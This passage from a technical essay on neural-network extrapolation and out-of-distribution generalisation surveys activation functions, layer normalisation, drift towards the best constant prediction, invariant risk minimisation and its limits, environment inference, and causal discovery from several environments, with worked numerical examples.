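Replacing ReLU changes the shape of the continuation. Xu and colleagues tried three alternatives and found that networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target:

- Networks with the S-shaped tanh function extrapolated a tanh target but not the others. The training range also had to be wide enough, presumably so that it included the flat parts of the curve.
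- Networks with the activation $x^2$ extrapolated a quadratic target if they had two layers, but not with four. A two-layer network of this kind computes a quadratic polynomial and a four-layer one a polynomial of degree eight, whose extra terms can grow very quickly outside the data.
- Networks with cosine activations could extrapolate a cosine. They were so hard to train that Xu and colleagues only used targets with one or two inputs, and reported only the networks that had fitted the training data reasonably well.

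Tanh and the similar sigmoid function level off on both sides, and so do networks built from them. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that, for networks with a single input, the prediction approaches a constant exponentially fast. The proof concerns the limit as $x$ goes to infinity, although their informal summary places this behaviour at the border of the training range. The speed also depends on the trained parameters, so the prediction can change a lot before it settles. When Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ on $[-3, 3]$ with a sigmoid network, its output kept rising from 9 at the edges and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

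A sigmoid network's output levels off far from the training data, so the network does best when the target levels off too. In Dakhmouche and Gorji's tests, a sigmoid network had a mean squared error outside the training range of 0.0018 on a tanh target and 1.17 on a sine. Xu and colleagues found similar results for tanh.

Rocha and colleagues found that networks using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, usually grow on both sides of the training data. This is harder to predict from the graph of one unit, because each unit is nearly flat on one side and nearly linear on the other. In a network of 64 units fitted to $x^2$, 34 units were nearly linear on the right and 30 on the left, and their combined slopes were $+5.50$ on the right and $-5.93$ on the left. At $x = 200$ and $x = -200$ the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, compared with a true value of 40,000.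 Of 15 networks with different widths and seeds, 14 grew without limit on both sides.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation can also stop linear growth. It shifts and rescales the values within a layer to have mean zero and variance one for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses its effect on infinitely wide networks. Without it, for networks of any depth with ReLU or similar activations, there is a finite training set for which the average prediction over random starts is unbounded across inputs. This extends the earlier result on growth to networks with more than one hidden layer. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the average prediction for any training set has a finite bound that holds for all inputs.

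In the simplest case, where normalisation follows the first layer, a network's output approaches a limit as its input grows. The bias hardly matters for a very large input, so doubling the input roughly doubles every value in the layer. Rescaling those values to variance one cancels the doubling, so the limit depends on the input's direction but not its size.

Ziomek and colleagues confirmed the difference with finite networks on sine, linear and quadratic targets. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. Levelling off avoids extreme outputs, but it also prevents the network from correctly continuing a linear target. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for linear targets therefore requires a network without normalisation.

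The bound depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalisation can have parameter settings that fit the training data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Gradient training from a random start avoids these settings, at least when the network is infinitely wide.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied images and text, where each input has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. They compared a network's predictions with the optimal constant solution, the output that would have the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

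$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(c, y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and the $y_i$ are the training labels. For squared error this is the average label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. They also used a Gaussian likelihood loss, with which the network predicts a mean and a spread. The best constant is then the mean and spread of all training labels.

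Kang and colleagues used eight datasets: two collections of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), pictures of household objects, two collections with new subtypes of familiar animals or objects, skin-lesion images, faces labelled by age, and Amazon reviews. The shifts included noise and blur, sketches in place of photographs, patients from other countries, and reviews by other users. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. The more accurate this classifier was, the closer the original network's predictions were to the best constant prediction. The pattern held for all three losses and for convolutional networks and transformers.

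The spread predicted by the Gaussian networks grew as the shift increased, which counts against the simpler explanation that outputs just shrink towards zero on strange inputs. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker, because the researchers made that shift larger by keeping only shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have produced part of the drift.

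The proposed mechanism has two parts, the first of which is that the signal from the input fades. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix, and after training these matrices respond strongly to only a few directions. For instance, a matrix with the single row $(1, 0)$ turns the features $(3, 0)$ into 3 but the equally long features $(0, 3)$ into 0. Kang and colleagues measured trained networks and found that the features of shifted inputs aligned less well with the weights and that the signal weakened from layer to layer.

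The second part is the output that the biases alone produce once the signal is gone. In the networks examined, this output was close to the best constant prediction. The signal also faded in an ImageNet network and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that out-of-distribution inputs tend to have features closer to the origin than familiar inputs do, which supports the first part.

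Kang and colleagues also prove versions of both parts for two-class problems, using deep ReLU networks with no bias except possibly in the last layer. When such networks are sufficiently deep and wide, the trained weight matrices respond almost only to a single direction, so an input that misses this direction in any layer produces a small output. The bias is proportional to the sum of the labels ($+1$ or $-1$) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore matches the best constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which the theorem does not guarantee.

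Predictions on unfamiliar inputs do not always drift toward the best constant. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels in whatever way most increases the network's error, the features became larger instead of smaller and the predictions moved away from the best constant. The same happened when they added impulse noise (random extreme pixels) to face images, although blurring the faces produced the usual drift. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus still contain a strong version of a feature the network relies on.

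*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies a transformer that takes a whole table of labelled rows as input and predicts the labels of new rows. It proves that all sufficiently distant new rows receive the same prediction, so the model's accuracy on them is the share for which that prediction is right. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the model gives almost equal weight to all the labelled rows when predicting labels for these distant rows. The resulting constant prediction is not necessarily the best one.

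Reverting to a constant can be a useful default, even though it is not correct extrapolation. Kang and colleagues considered a task with ten classes in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. The best constant prediction of the reward is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ for each class and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the inputs became less like the training data. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data, and it earned much less on the shifted inputs.

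### Why both patterns can hold

Linear growth and reversion to a constant need not conflict, because researchers observed them under different changes to the input. Linear growth occurs along a ray from the origin, where an input grows in size but keeps its direction. Reversion to a constant was observed on inputs such as rotated digits and sketches, whose pixel values stay in the usual range, so mostly their direction changes. Kang and colleagues' theory also limits inputs to a ball of fixed radius.

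In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and more generally $f(tv) = t f(v)$ for any $t > 0$. The prediction is the input's size multiplied by a slope that depends on the input's direction. Reversion means that this slope tends to be small in unfamiliar directions, while linear growth means that the output still grows in proportion to $t$. If the slope is 0.05, the output is 0.05 at size 1 and 5 at size 100. With biases, the prediction starts near some constant instead of near zero.

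Suppose the output is a classifier's score for one class minus its score for the other. A difference of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 51% for the first class, close to an even guess, but a difference of 5 corresponds to 99.3%. This agrees with a 2019 proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data, which Rocha and colleagues cite. A change in brightness can move an image far from the training data. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot whose camera records brighter pixels than any in training.

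Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently, restricting their claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and attributing the constant predictions to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation and the upper limit of one on probabilities. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends without it. A limit on the output doesn't imply reversion either, and the 99.3% result is a counterexample. The difference between changing an input's size and changing its direction seems to explain more, though I know of no experiment that varies the two separately.

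### Similarity to the training data during training

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, measured how the kernel changes in networks of ordinary width. Their starting point is a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020. For squared loss and very small training steps, the change in the prediction at a query $x$ over a training run of length $T$ is

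$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) = -\frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int_0^T \big(f_t(x_n) - y_n\big)\, K_t(x, x_n)\, dt.$$

Here $f_t$ is the network at time $t$, and $K_t(x, x_n)$ is the inner product of the network's gradients at $x$ and $x_n$, as in the NTK but with the parameters at time $t$. Each training example changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its error and its similarity to $x$, as measured by $K_t$. If all the similarities are zero, the prediction stays at its random starting value.

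A bias in the output layer adds exactly 1 to the similarity of every pair of inputs, so training this bias moves all predictions by the same amount. The prediction for a query with no other similarity to the training data therefore ends at its starting value plus a constant. This is a simple version of the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe.

Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and compared its gradients on the digits with those on the letters M, N, U, V and A. The gradients for letters and digits had low similarity throughout, and no letter's gradients closely matched those of a particular digit. When tested on printed digits, the network recognised 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well and the others poorly, with higher accuracy where the gradients were more similar. These comparisons used only ten images per class, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they establish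 how general it is.

A network can fail to extrapolate even a straight line. In one small example, the target is $y = 2x + 1$, the training inputs run from 0 to 1.98, and the network has six ReLU units. If all six breakpoints start at 1, every unit is active on part of the data, and the test error falls steadily. If one breakpoint starts at 2 instead, its unit outputs zero on every training example, so training never changes its parameters. The unit becomes active only for inputs above 2, where it adds its random starting slope to the slope the other five have learned. A starting slope of 0.5, for example, would turn a correctly learned slope of 2 into 2.5.

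## What several environments add, and what is lost when they are pooled

Comparing environments can provide information that no single environment contains. In the earlier example of a cause $X_1$, a label $Y$ and an effect $X_2$, a least-squares fit on both features changes between the environments with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, while a fit on $X_1$ alone stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this comparison into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

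### The invariance principle

IRM splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a predictor $w$, which turns the features into an output. The principle is to find a representation for which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}},$$

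where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments and $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. Without the constraint, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that examples with the same features have the same average label in every environment where those features occur.

In the example, one can solve the constraint by hand. Take a linear prediction $aX_1 + bX_2$ and ask when no rescaling of it would lower the squared error. In an environment with variance $\sigma^2$, the condition is

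$$a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 + \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2} = a + 2b.$$

With one environment, infinitely many pairs $(a, b)$ satisfy this equation. They form an ellipse that includes the ERM solution. A second environment adds a second equation. Subtracting the equation for $\sigma^2 = 20$ from the one for $\sigma^2 = 10$ leaves $b^2/20 = 0$, so $b$ must be 0 and $a$ must be 0 or 1. With $a = 0$, the model always predicts zero, which is invariant but useless, and IRM rules it out because its loss is higher. Two environments are enough here to single out $X_1$.

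With only one environment, the IRM constraint never changes the result. Let $w^*$ and $\Phi^*$ be the pair with the lowest loss in that environment, which is the ERM solution. No other predictor $\bar w$ can do better on top of $\Phi^*$, because the pair $\bar w$ and $\Phi^*$ would then have a loss below the lowest possible one. So $w^*$ is optimal on top of $\Phi^*$, as the constraint requires. Since the constraint can only remove candidates, the ERM solution is also the IRM solution. This holds for any network and any loss. Randomly splitting the data into two artificial environments doesn't help, because both halves come from the same distribution and, apart from sampling noise, have the same optimal predictors.

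The exact problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which fixes the predictor at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

The gradient measures how much a small rescaling of the output would change the loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. With one environment, the penalty is zero at the ERM solution if the network can rescale its own output, so IRMv1 also reduces to ERM.

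They tested IRMv1 on coloured handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network trained with ERM was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. A network trained with IRMv1 was 70.8% and 66.9% accurate. Because of the flipped labels, no rule based on the digit's shape can exceed 75%. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the settings for IRMv1 had been selected partly by performance in the test environment, which a real user could not do.

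### The number of environments needed

The coloured digits have one spurious feature, and two environments were enough to expose it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many IRM needs when there are more. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and all features are normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. The mean vector of the invariant features, $y\mu_c$, is the same in every environment. That of the $d_e$ spurious features, $y\mu_e$, differs between environments. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. Under mild conditions, the IRM solution is the best predictor that uses only invariant features if and only if

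$$E > d_e.$$

With fewer environments, several spurious features can combine into one that looks invariant. Suppose there are two spurious features, with noise of variance 1 and mean vectors of $(2, 1)$ in the first environment and $(1, 2)$ in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the environments, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both, so it meets the IRM constraint. A third environment would show that the sum is not invariant, unless that environment's mean vector lay on the line through the other two.

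The sum also lowers the training loss, so IRM favours using it. If we add one invariant feature with mean 1 and noise variance 1, that feature alone predicts balanced labels with 84% accuracy, the sum of the spurious features alone with 98%, and the best predictor that uses both with 99%. If the spurious means change to $(-2, -1)$ in a new environment, the accuracy of the predictor that uses both falls to about 7%, while the invariant feature still gives 84%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that when $E \le d_e$, a predictor with no invariant features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the spurious signal is strong enough.

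Photographs may well have hundreds of spurious features, but few collections have hundreds of labelled environments. The condition does not rule out success with fewer environments when only a few spurious features matter, as with the digits. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that two environments were enough in many problems, although their theorem for linear regression requires a number that grows with the dimension of the input.

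For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can almost satisfy the IRMv1 objective and still fail far from the training environments. The predictor they construct uses all the features, as ERM would, except near the training environments' spurious means, where it uses only the invariant features. Almost every training example falls near one of those means, so the penalty is tiny. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and a region around each mean that reaches 1.22 times the typical length of the noise, at most one training example in about 37 trillion falls outside these regions. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside them. If the spurious features also point strongly to the wrong label there, the error can exceed 97%.

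The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but gradient training might not find it. Still, a low loss and a low penalty in the training environments don't guarantee success in a distant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that training environments covering the whole range of possible conditions would solve the problem, but that ERM should then do just as well.

IRMv1 also imposes a weaker condition than the original constraint, because its penalty tests only whether rescaling the output would help. Kamath and colleagues show the effect in a version of the coloured digits reduced to two binary features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in training but 10% in the test. The test loss, defined as half the mean squared error, was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the weaker condition.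 Adding training environments made no difference as long as colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in each. All three predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers, so they differed in confidence but not in accuracy. In experiments with real networks on matching images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error.

Even an invariance that truly holds across the training environments may fail in others. Kamath and colleagues study families of environments in which a parameter $\theta$, such as the share of cows on grass, determines the data distribution. If the distribution is only assumed to vary continuously with $\theta$, an invariance can hold in infinitely many training environments and fail in others. An analytic function is more constrained, because its behaviour on any short interval determines it everywhere. The ramp added to a fitted curve, for example, is continuous but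 not analytic. If the distribution varies analytically with $\theta$, and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariance. Training on several environments therefore replaces the problem of extrapolating to new inputs with that of extrapolating to new environments, which also requires a structural assumption.

### Stronger limits for classification

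In linear regression, the labels determine the slope of a line that extends to any distance, whereas a class label only indicates which side of a boundary an example is on. If the invariant features have a limited range in training and a gap separates the two classes, many boundaries fit in the gap, and they give different answers elsewhere. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no algorithm can then guarantee the lowest possible error in every new environment, however many training environments it has. Such a guarantee requires the invariant features in a new environment to stay within their training support.

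Even that restriction is not enough for ERM or IRM. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the label equals an invariant feature $X_{\text{inv}}$ that is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature $X_{\text{spu}}$ copies it with a probability that depends on the environment. A rule that predicts 1 when $X_{\text{inv}} + 0.5 X_{\text{spu}}$ exceeds 0.75 is correct for all four combinations of zeros and ones. It therefore makes no errors in any training environment, and adding more such environments would not reveal that it relies on $X_{\text{spu}}$. But if $X_{\text{spu}}$ takes the value 2 in a new environment, the rule predicts 1 even when $X_{\text{inv}}$ is 0.

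In this example, the invariant features contain all the information about the label that the input has. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people are like this, because an annotator looks at the animal and not at the ground. If they are right, IRM would have no advantage over ERM on the cows and camels that motivated it. The coloured digits are different because the flipped labels gave colour some information about the label that shape lacked. In a version without this extra information, IRM did no better than ERM.

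Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which selects the model with the lowest output entropy among those with low enough error. Entropy measures how much information a variable carries. In the example, a representation with both features has more entropy than one with $X_{\text{inv}}$ alone, so the bottleneck drops $X_{\text{spu}}$. They prove that this works for linear classification when the invariant features determine the label apart from random noise, have a gap between the classes and stay within their training support. The theorem also assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. It requires neither the IRM constraint nor a minimum number of environments, so it appears to apply to a single environment. In one synthetic test with three environments, the error rate was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and zero for ERM with the bottleneck.

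However, a preference for low entropy can select the wrong feature. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, with some noise, and a third variable copies the label with less noise. The third variable has lower entropy than the two coins together and predicts better, but its relation to the label can change, and only comparing environments would show that it is spurious. Ahuja and colleagues combine the bottleneck with the IRM penalty to cover both cases, but the combination does not reliably keep the bottleneck's advantage. With six environments in the test above, it had an error rate of 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck without the penalty.

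### Two processes behind one table

IRM requires a record of which environment each example came from, and many datasets have none. Several methods try to infer the missing environment labels from the pooled data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their counterexample has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a binary label $Y$, and two environments of equal size.

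In process A, $X_1$ is the invariant feature, and $Y$ equals it with probability 0.75 in both environments. $X_2$ then equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. In process B, the roles are reversed. $Y$ equals $X_2$ with probability 0.85 in both environments, and $X_1$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of examples in which each feature matches the label:

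| | Both match | Only $X_1$ | Only $X_2$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A, first environment | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Process A, second environment | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Process B, first environment | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Process B, second environment | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| **Either process, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

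With environment labels, the processes are easy to tell apart. In process A, $X_1$ matches the label in 75% of examples in both environments, while in process B it matches in 80% of examples in the first and 70% in the second. When the environments are pooled, the two processes have identical distributions, so more examples would not help to distinguish them. Similarly, in Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 1, more examples don't help to separate two curves that agree on the whole training window.

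Every combination of features appears in this table, so the problem differs from the one in the camel-on-grass example. The pooled data determine the best prediction for every input under the pooled distribution, but not which feature will remain reliable in a new environment. A pool's wide support is one reason to pretrain large models on broad data, but it does not by itself identify that feature.

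Lin and colleagues confirmed the result on coloured digits. They compared the usual dataset, in which shape is invariant, with a new one in which colour is invariant. They tested standard ERM and IRM, along with two methods that use no environment labels, EIIL and LfF. EIIL uses a first, standard model to infer environments, then looks for features that are invariant across them. LfF gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies. In the test environment, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

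| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL matched IRM on the first dataset without environment labels, but not on the second. It relied on shape in both, while ERM and LfF relied mainly on colour in both. Only IRM, which used environment labels, adapted to each dataset. The two pools have essentially the same distribution of shape, colour and label, so a method without environment labels has no basis for treating them differently. If such a method scores well on the first dataset, it is therefore because its built-in preference happens to suit that dataset.

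The general theorem covers any distribution of inputs and labels that comes from mixing environments. For each such distribution, another process produces the same distribution but has a different set of invariant features, at least one of which is spurious in the original process.

### What an auxiliary variable can restore

A recorded time or place can partly replace the missing environment labels. Lin and colleagues prove that such an auxiliary variable, $Z$, identifies the invariant features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. First, once the invariant features are known, grouping the examples by $Z$ must not add information about the label, whatever the grouping. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some grouping by $Z$ in which its relation to the label changes. Both conditions are also necessary for their method, ZIN, which searches for the grouping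 that makes the model's features look least invariant and trains the model to do well even under that grouping.

The first condition excludes some obvious choices of $Z$. Grouping by the label would fail, because every example in a group would have the same label and no feature would look invariant. Lin and colleagues show that EIIL gives each example its own independent weight, which fails for a similar reason. The second condition fails when all the data come from a single environment, as when $Z$ is a timestamp but nothing changed over time.

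In an artificial dataset where the spurious relation changed halfway through, ZIN received only the time of each example. Its average accuracy over four test environments was 87.5%, compared with 87.6% for IRM given the true environments and 75.4% for ERM. The researchers also predicted house prices, training on houses built up to 1950 and testing on later ones. With the year of construction as $Z$, ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM given ten-year periods as environments.

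The choice of auxiliary variable $Z$ affected accuracy when the researchers classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy with climate than with location to a violation of the first condition, since climate itself helps to predict what grows in a place. EIIL reached 64.8% without any auxiliary variable, so its built-in preference seems to have suited this task.

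*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar impossibility for graph data such as molecules, then proposes an assumption to avoid it. The invariant part of the graph must be either more strongly related to the label than the spurious part in every training environment, or more weakly related in every one. They state that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. Yet both processes in the table appear to satisfy the assumption, since the spurious feature is the stronger one throughout process A and the weaker one throughout process B. Knowing which case applies can separate them. Chen and colleagues' method relies for this knowledge on an assistant model that is especially sensitive to the spurious part, and someone has to choose that model.

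Pooling can bias ordinary statistical methods too. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, give conditions under which differences between environments identify the invariant predictors. For a single spurious predictor, it helps if the strength of its dependence on the outcome, relative to its own noise, changes between environments. A change in the mean or variance of an invariant predictor also helps. They also prove that Bayesian methods that pool the environments and ignore such differences can be systematically biased towards including spurious predictors.

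### Causal direction from a single distribution

The impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues does not restrict the process that produced the data. If the modeller excludes some processes, a single distribution can reveal which variables are causes and which are effects. A common restriction is additive noise, where each variable equals a function of its causes plus noise independent of them. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, credit the nonlinear version of this result to Hoyer and colleagues (2008). Shimizu and colleagues (2006) proved a linear version with non-Gaussian noise.

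For example, let the cause $X$ and the noise $N$ be independent fair coin tosses, each equal to 0 or 1, and let the effect be $Y = X + N$. The spread of $Y$ around its mean is the same for both values of $X$, but the spread of $X$ depends on $Y$. If $Y$ is 0 or 2, $X$ is certain, but if $Y$ is 1, $X$ can be either 0 or 1. $X$ therefore can't be written as a function of $Y$ plus independent noise, so only the direction from $X$ to $Y$ fits the assumption.

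The method fails when the relation is linear and all variables are Gaussian, because both directions then fit equally well. Arjovsky and colleagues' example, in which one feature is a cause of $Y$ and the other an effect, is linear and Gaussian, so data from one environment cannot identify which feature is the effect. If all the noise were uniform instead, the distribution from one environment would in principle be enough to establish the order $X_1$, $Y$, $X_2$, and a modeller could drop $X_2$ without seeing a second environment.

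This is an exception to the rule that one environment cannot identify the spurious feature, but a narrow one. The variables must be measured directly, which rules out raw pixels, and there must be no hidden common causes. The result identifies the direction of the causal arrows, but it does not guarantee that the mechanism behind $Y$ will stay the same in a new environment, and it does not determine the function outside the training range. For example, if the additive-noise model is $Y = f(X) + N$ and the training data cover $X$ between $-3$ and 3, adding a ramp to $f$ beyond 3 does not change the training distribution.

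### How few extra environments a causal graph needs

A causal graph shows which variables directly cause which others. Two recent results reduce the number of environments needed to identify one without assuming additive noise. Montagna proved in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify a graph of any size. The causal mechanisms may be nonlinear, but they must be invertible and stay the same across environments while the noise variances change. The proof required Gaussian noise, but Montagna and Locatello removed that requirement in 2026.

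As a linear example, suppose $X_2 = X_1 + N$, where $N$ has variance 1, and $X_1$ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another. The regression of $X_2$ on $X_1$ has slope 1 in both. The regression of $X_1$ on $X_2$ has slope 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so only the causal direction gives a stable relation.

For nonlinear mechanisms, Montagna and Locatello compare the gradient of the data's log density across environments. Subtracting one environment's gradient from another's removes a term that depends only on the mechanisms. For a variable that causes no others, the difference is a product of two factors. One depends only on that variable's noise, while the other depends on the mechanism and is the same for every pair of environments. A second auxiliary environment provides a second difference, and dividing one difference by the other removes the mechanism's factor. The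 remaining ratio is independent of all the other variables, which identifies the variable as one that causes no others. Removing that variable and repeating the procedure gives the whole causal order.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data with three environments, 3,000 observations from each and between 3 and 20 variables. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the causal links with 3 variables and 30% with 20. Established methods that use a single distribution did no better than a random order, but the researchers had deliberately generated data that violated those methods' assumptions. The theorem assumes that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, and that the noise of every variable changes between environments, which is a strong assumption when nobody designed the environments. The theorem also assumes that the noise has positive density over its whole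 domain, so it does not cover regions without data.

Montagna and Locatello's method needs three environments for any number of variables, while IRM, under the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues, needs more environments than there are spurious features. The requirements differ because the methods use different information. IRM compares only the best predictors of one label, using features that it must first extract from an unknown mixture. Montagna and Locatello use the full distribution of variables that have already been measured separately. Three environments may therefore be enough for a table of wages, prices and employment, but the pixels in photographs of camels would first have to be turned into such variables.

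## Assuming symmetries unless the data contradict them

Symmetry is one structural assumption that can replace data from other environments. A symmetry is a group of transformations that leave the label unchanged. "Group" means that combining two of the transformations, or undoing one, gives another member of the set. For example, rotating a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives a group of four transformations. If rotation never changes the label, a training set of upright pictures also determines the labels of rotated ones.

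The usual methods impose a symmetry in advance. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples with their original labels. An invariant architecture gives an input and its transformed versions the same output by construction. Mouli and Ribeiro classify both as forced invariance. Forcing an invariance works when the transformation doesn't change the correct label. But a half turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a network forced to be invariant to half turns has trouble telling them apart.

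Mouli and Ribeiro's method takes a list of known groups, assumes every symmetry on it, and drops only those that worsen the fit to the training data. Ordinary training has the opposite default, the "unseen-is-underspecified" hypothesis, which doesn't assume a symmetry without evidence for it in the data. Mouli and Ribeiro motivate their method with experiments that Murray Sidman and colleagues published in 1982. Young children who learned that F goes with D assumed, without any example, that D also goes with F, but monkeys and baboons did not.

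### Relevant and irrelevant transformations

In Mouli and Ribeiro's causal model, two equations produce each example:

$$X = T_{U_D, U_I} \circ X^{\text{hid}}, \qquad Y = h(X^{\text{hid}}, U_D, U_Y).$$

$X^{\text{hid}}$ is the hidden object in its standard form, such as an upright red digit. The random variable $U_D$ selects transformations from the groups that affect the label, and $U_I$ selects them from the groups that don't. $T$ applies the selected transformations, possibly alternating between the two kinds, and $U_Y$ is noise in the label. If the task is to report a digit and its colour, $U_D$ selects colour changes and $U_I$ selects rotations. The modeller supplies the list of groups but doesn't know which ones affect the label.

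To ask what would have happened under other conditions, one keeps the object, $U_D$ and $U_Y$ as they were and replaces $U_I$ with another variable $\tilde U_I$. The input may change, but the label stays the same because $U_I$ does not appear in the equation for $Y$. A representation $\Gamma$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$\Gamma(X) = \Gamma(X_{U_I \leftarrow \tilde U_I})$$

for every such replacement.

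A representation of this kind is enough for extrapolation. Suppose a predictor uses the features $\Gamma(X)$ and gives the correct label probabilities in the training environment. A test input has the same features and label as its training counterpart, so the predictor is equally accurate on it. This holds for any mixture of irrelevant transformations, including ones that never occur in training. The difficulty is finding $\Gamma$ without seeing a transformed input.

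(The term has a broader use elsewhere. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a predictor as counterfactually invariant to a variable if changing that variable, with everything else about the example held fixed, never changes the prediction. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* treats invariance to symmetry transformations as a separate problem.)

### Missing variation as evidence

Mouli and Ribeiro call the sampling "economical" when $U_I$ has the same value throughout the training data, as when every digit is upright. They assume that people who assemble a dataset vary only what matters for the task. Under this assumption, the absence of rotated digits counts as evidence that rotation is irrelevant.

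How strongly the absence of rotated pictures suggests that orientation is irrelevant depends on how the data were collected. Suppose a curator would include rotated pictures with probability 0.9 if orientation mattered and 0.2 if it didn't. Their absence is then eight times as likely if orientation is irrelevant (0.8 against 0.1), so someone who began undecided should now be 89% confident that orientation is irrelevant. If the first probability were 0.3 instead of 0.9, and the second were still 0.2, they should be only 53% confident.

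The assumption can also be wrong. A hospital that treats only adults has no records of children, but age still matters for the dose of a drug. Nobody can tell from the records whether the collectors left out a variable because it was irrelevant or because it was inconvenient.

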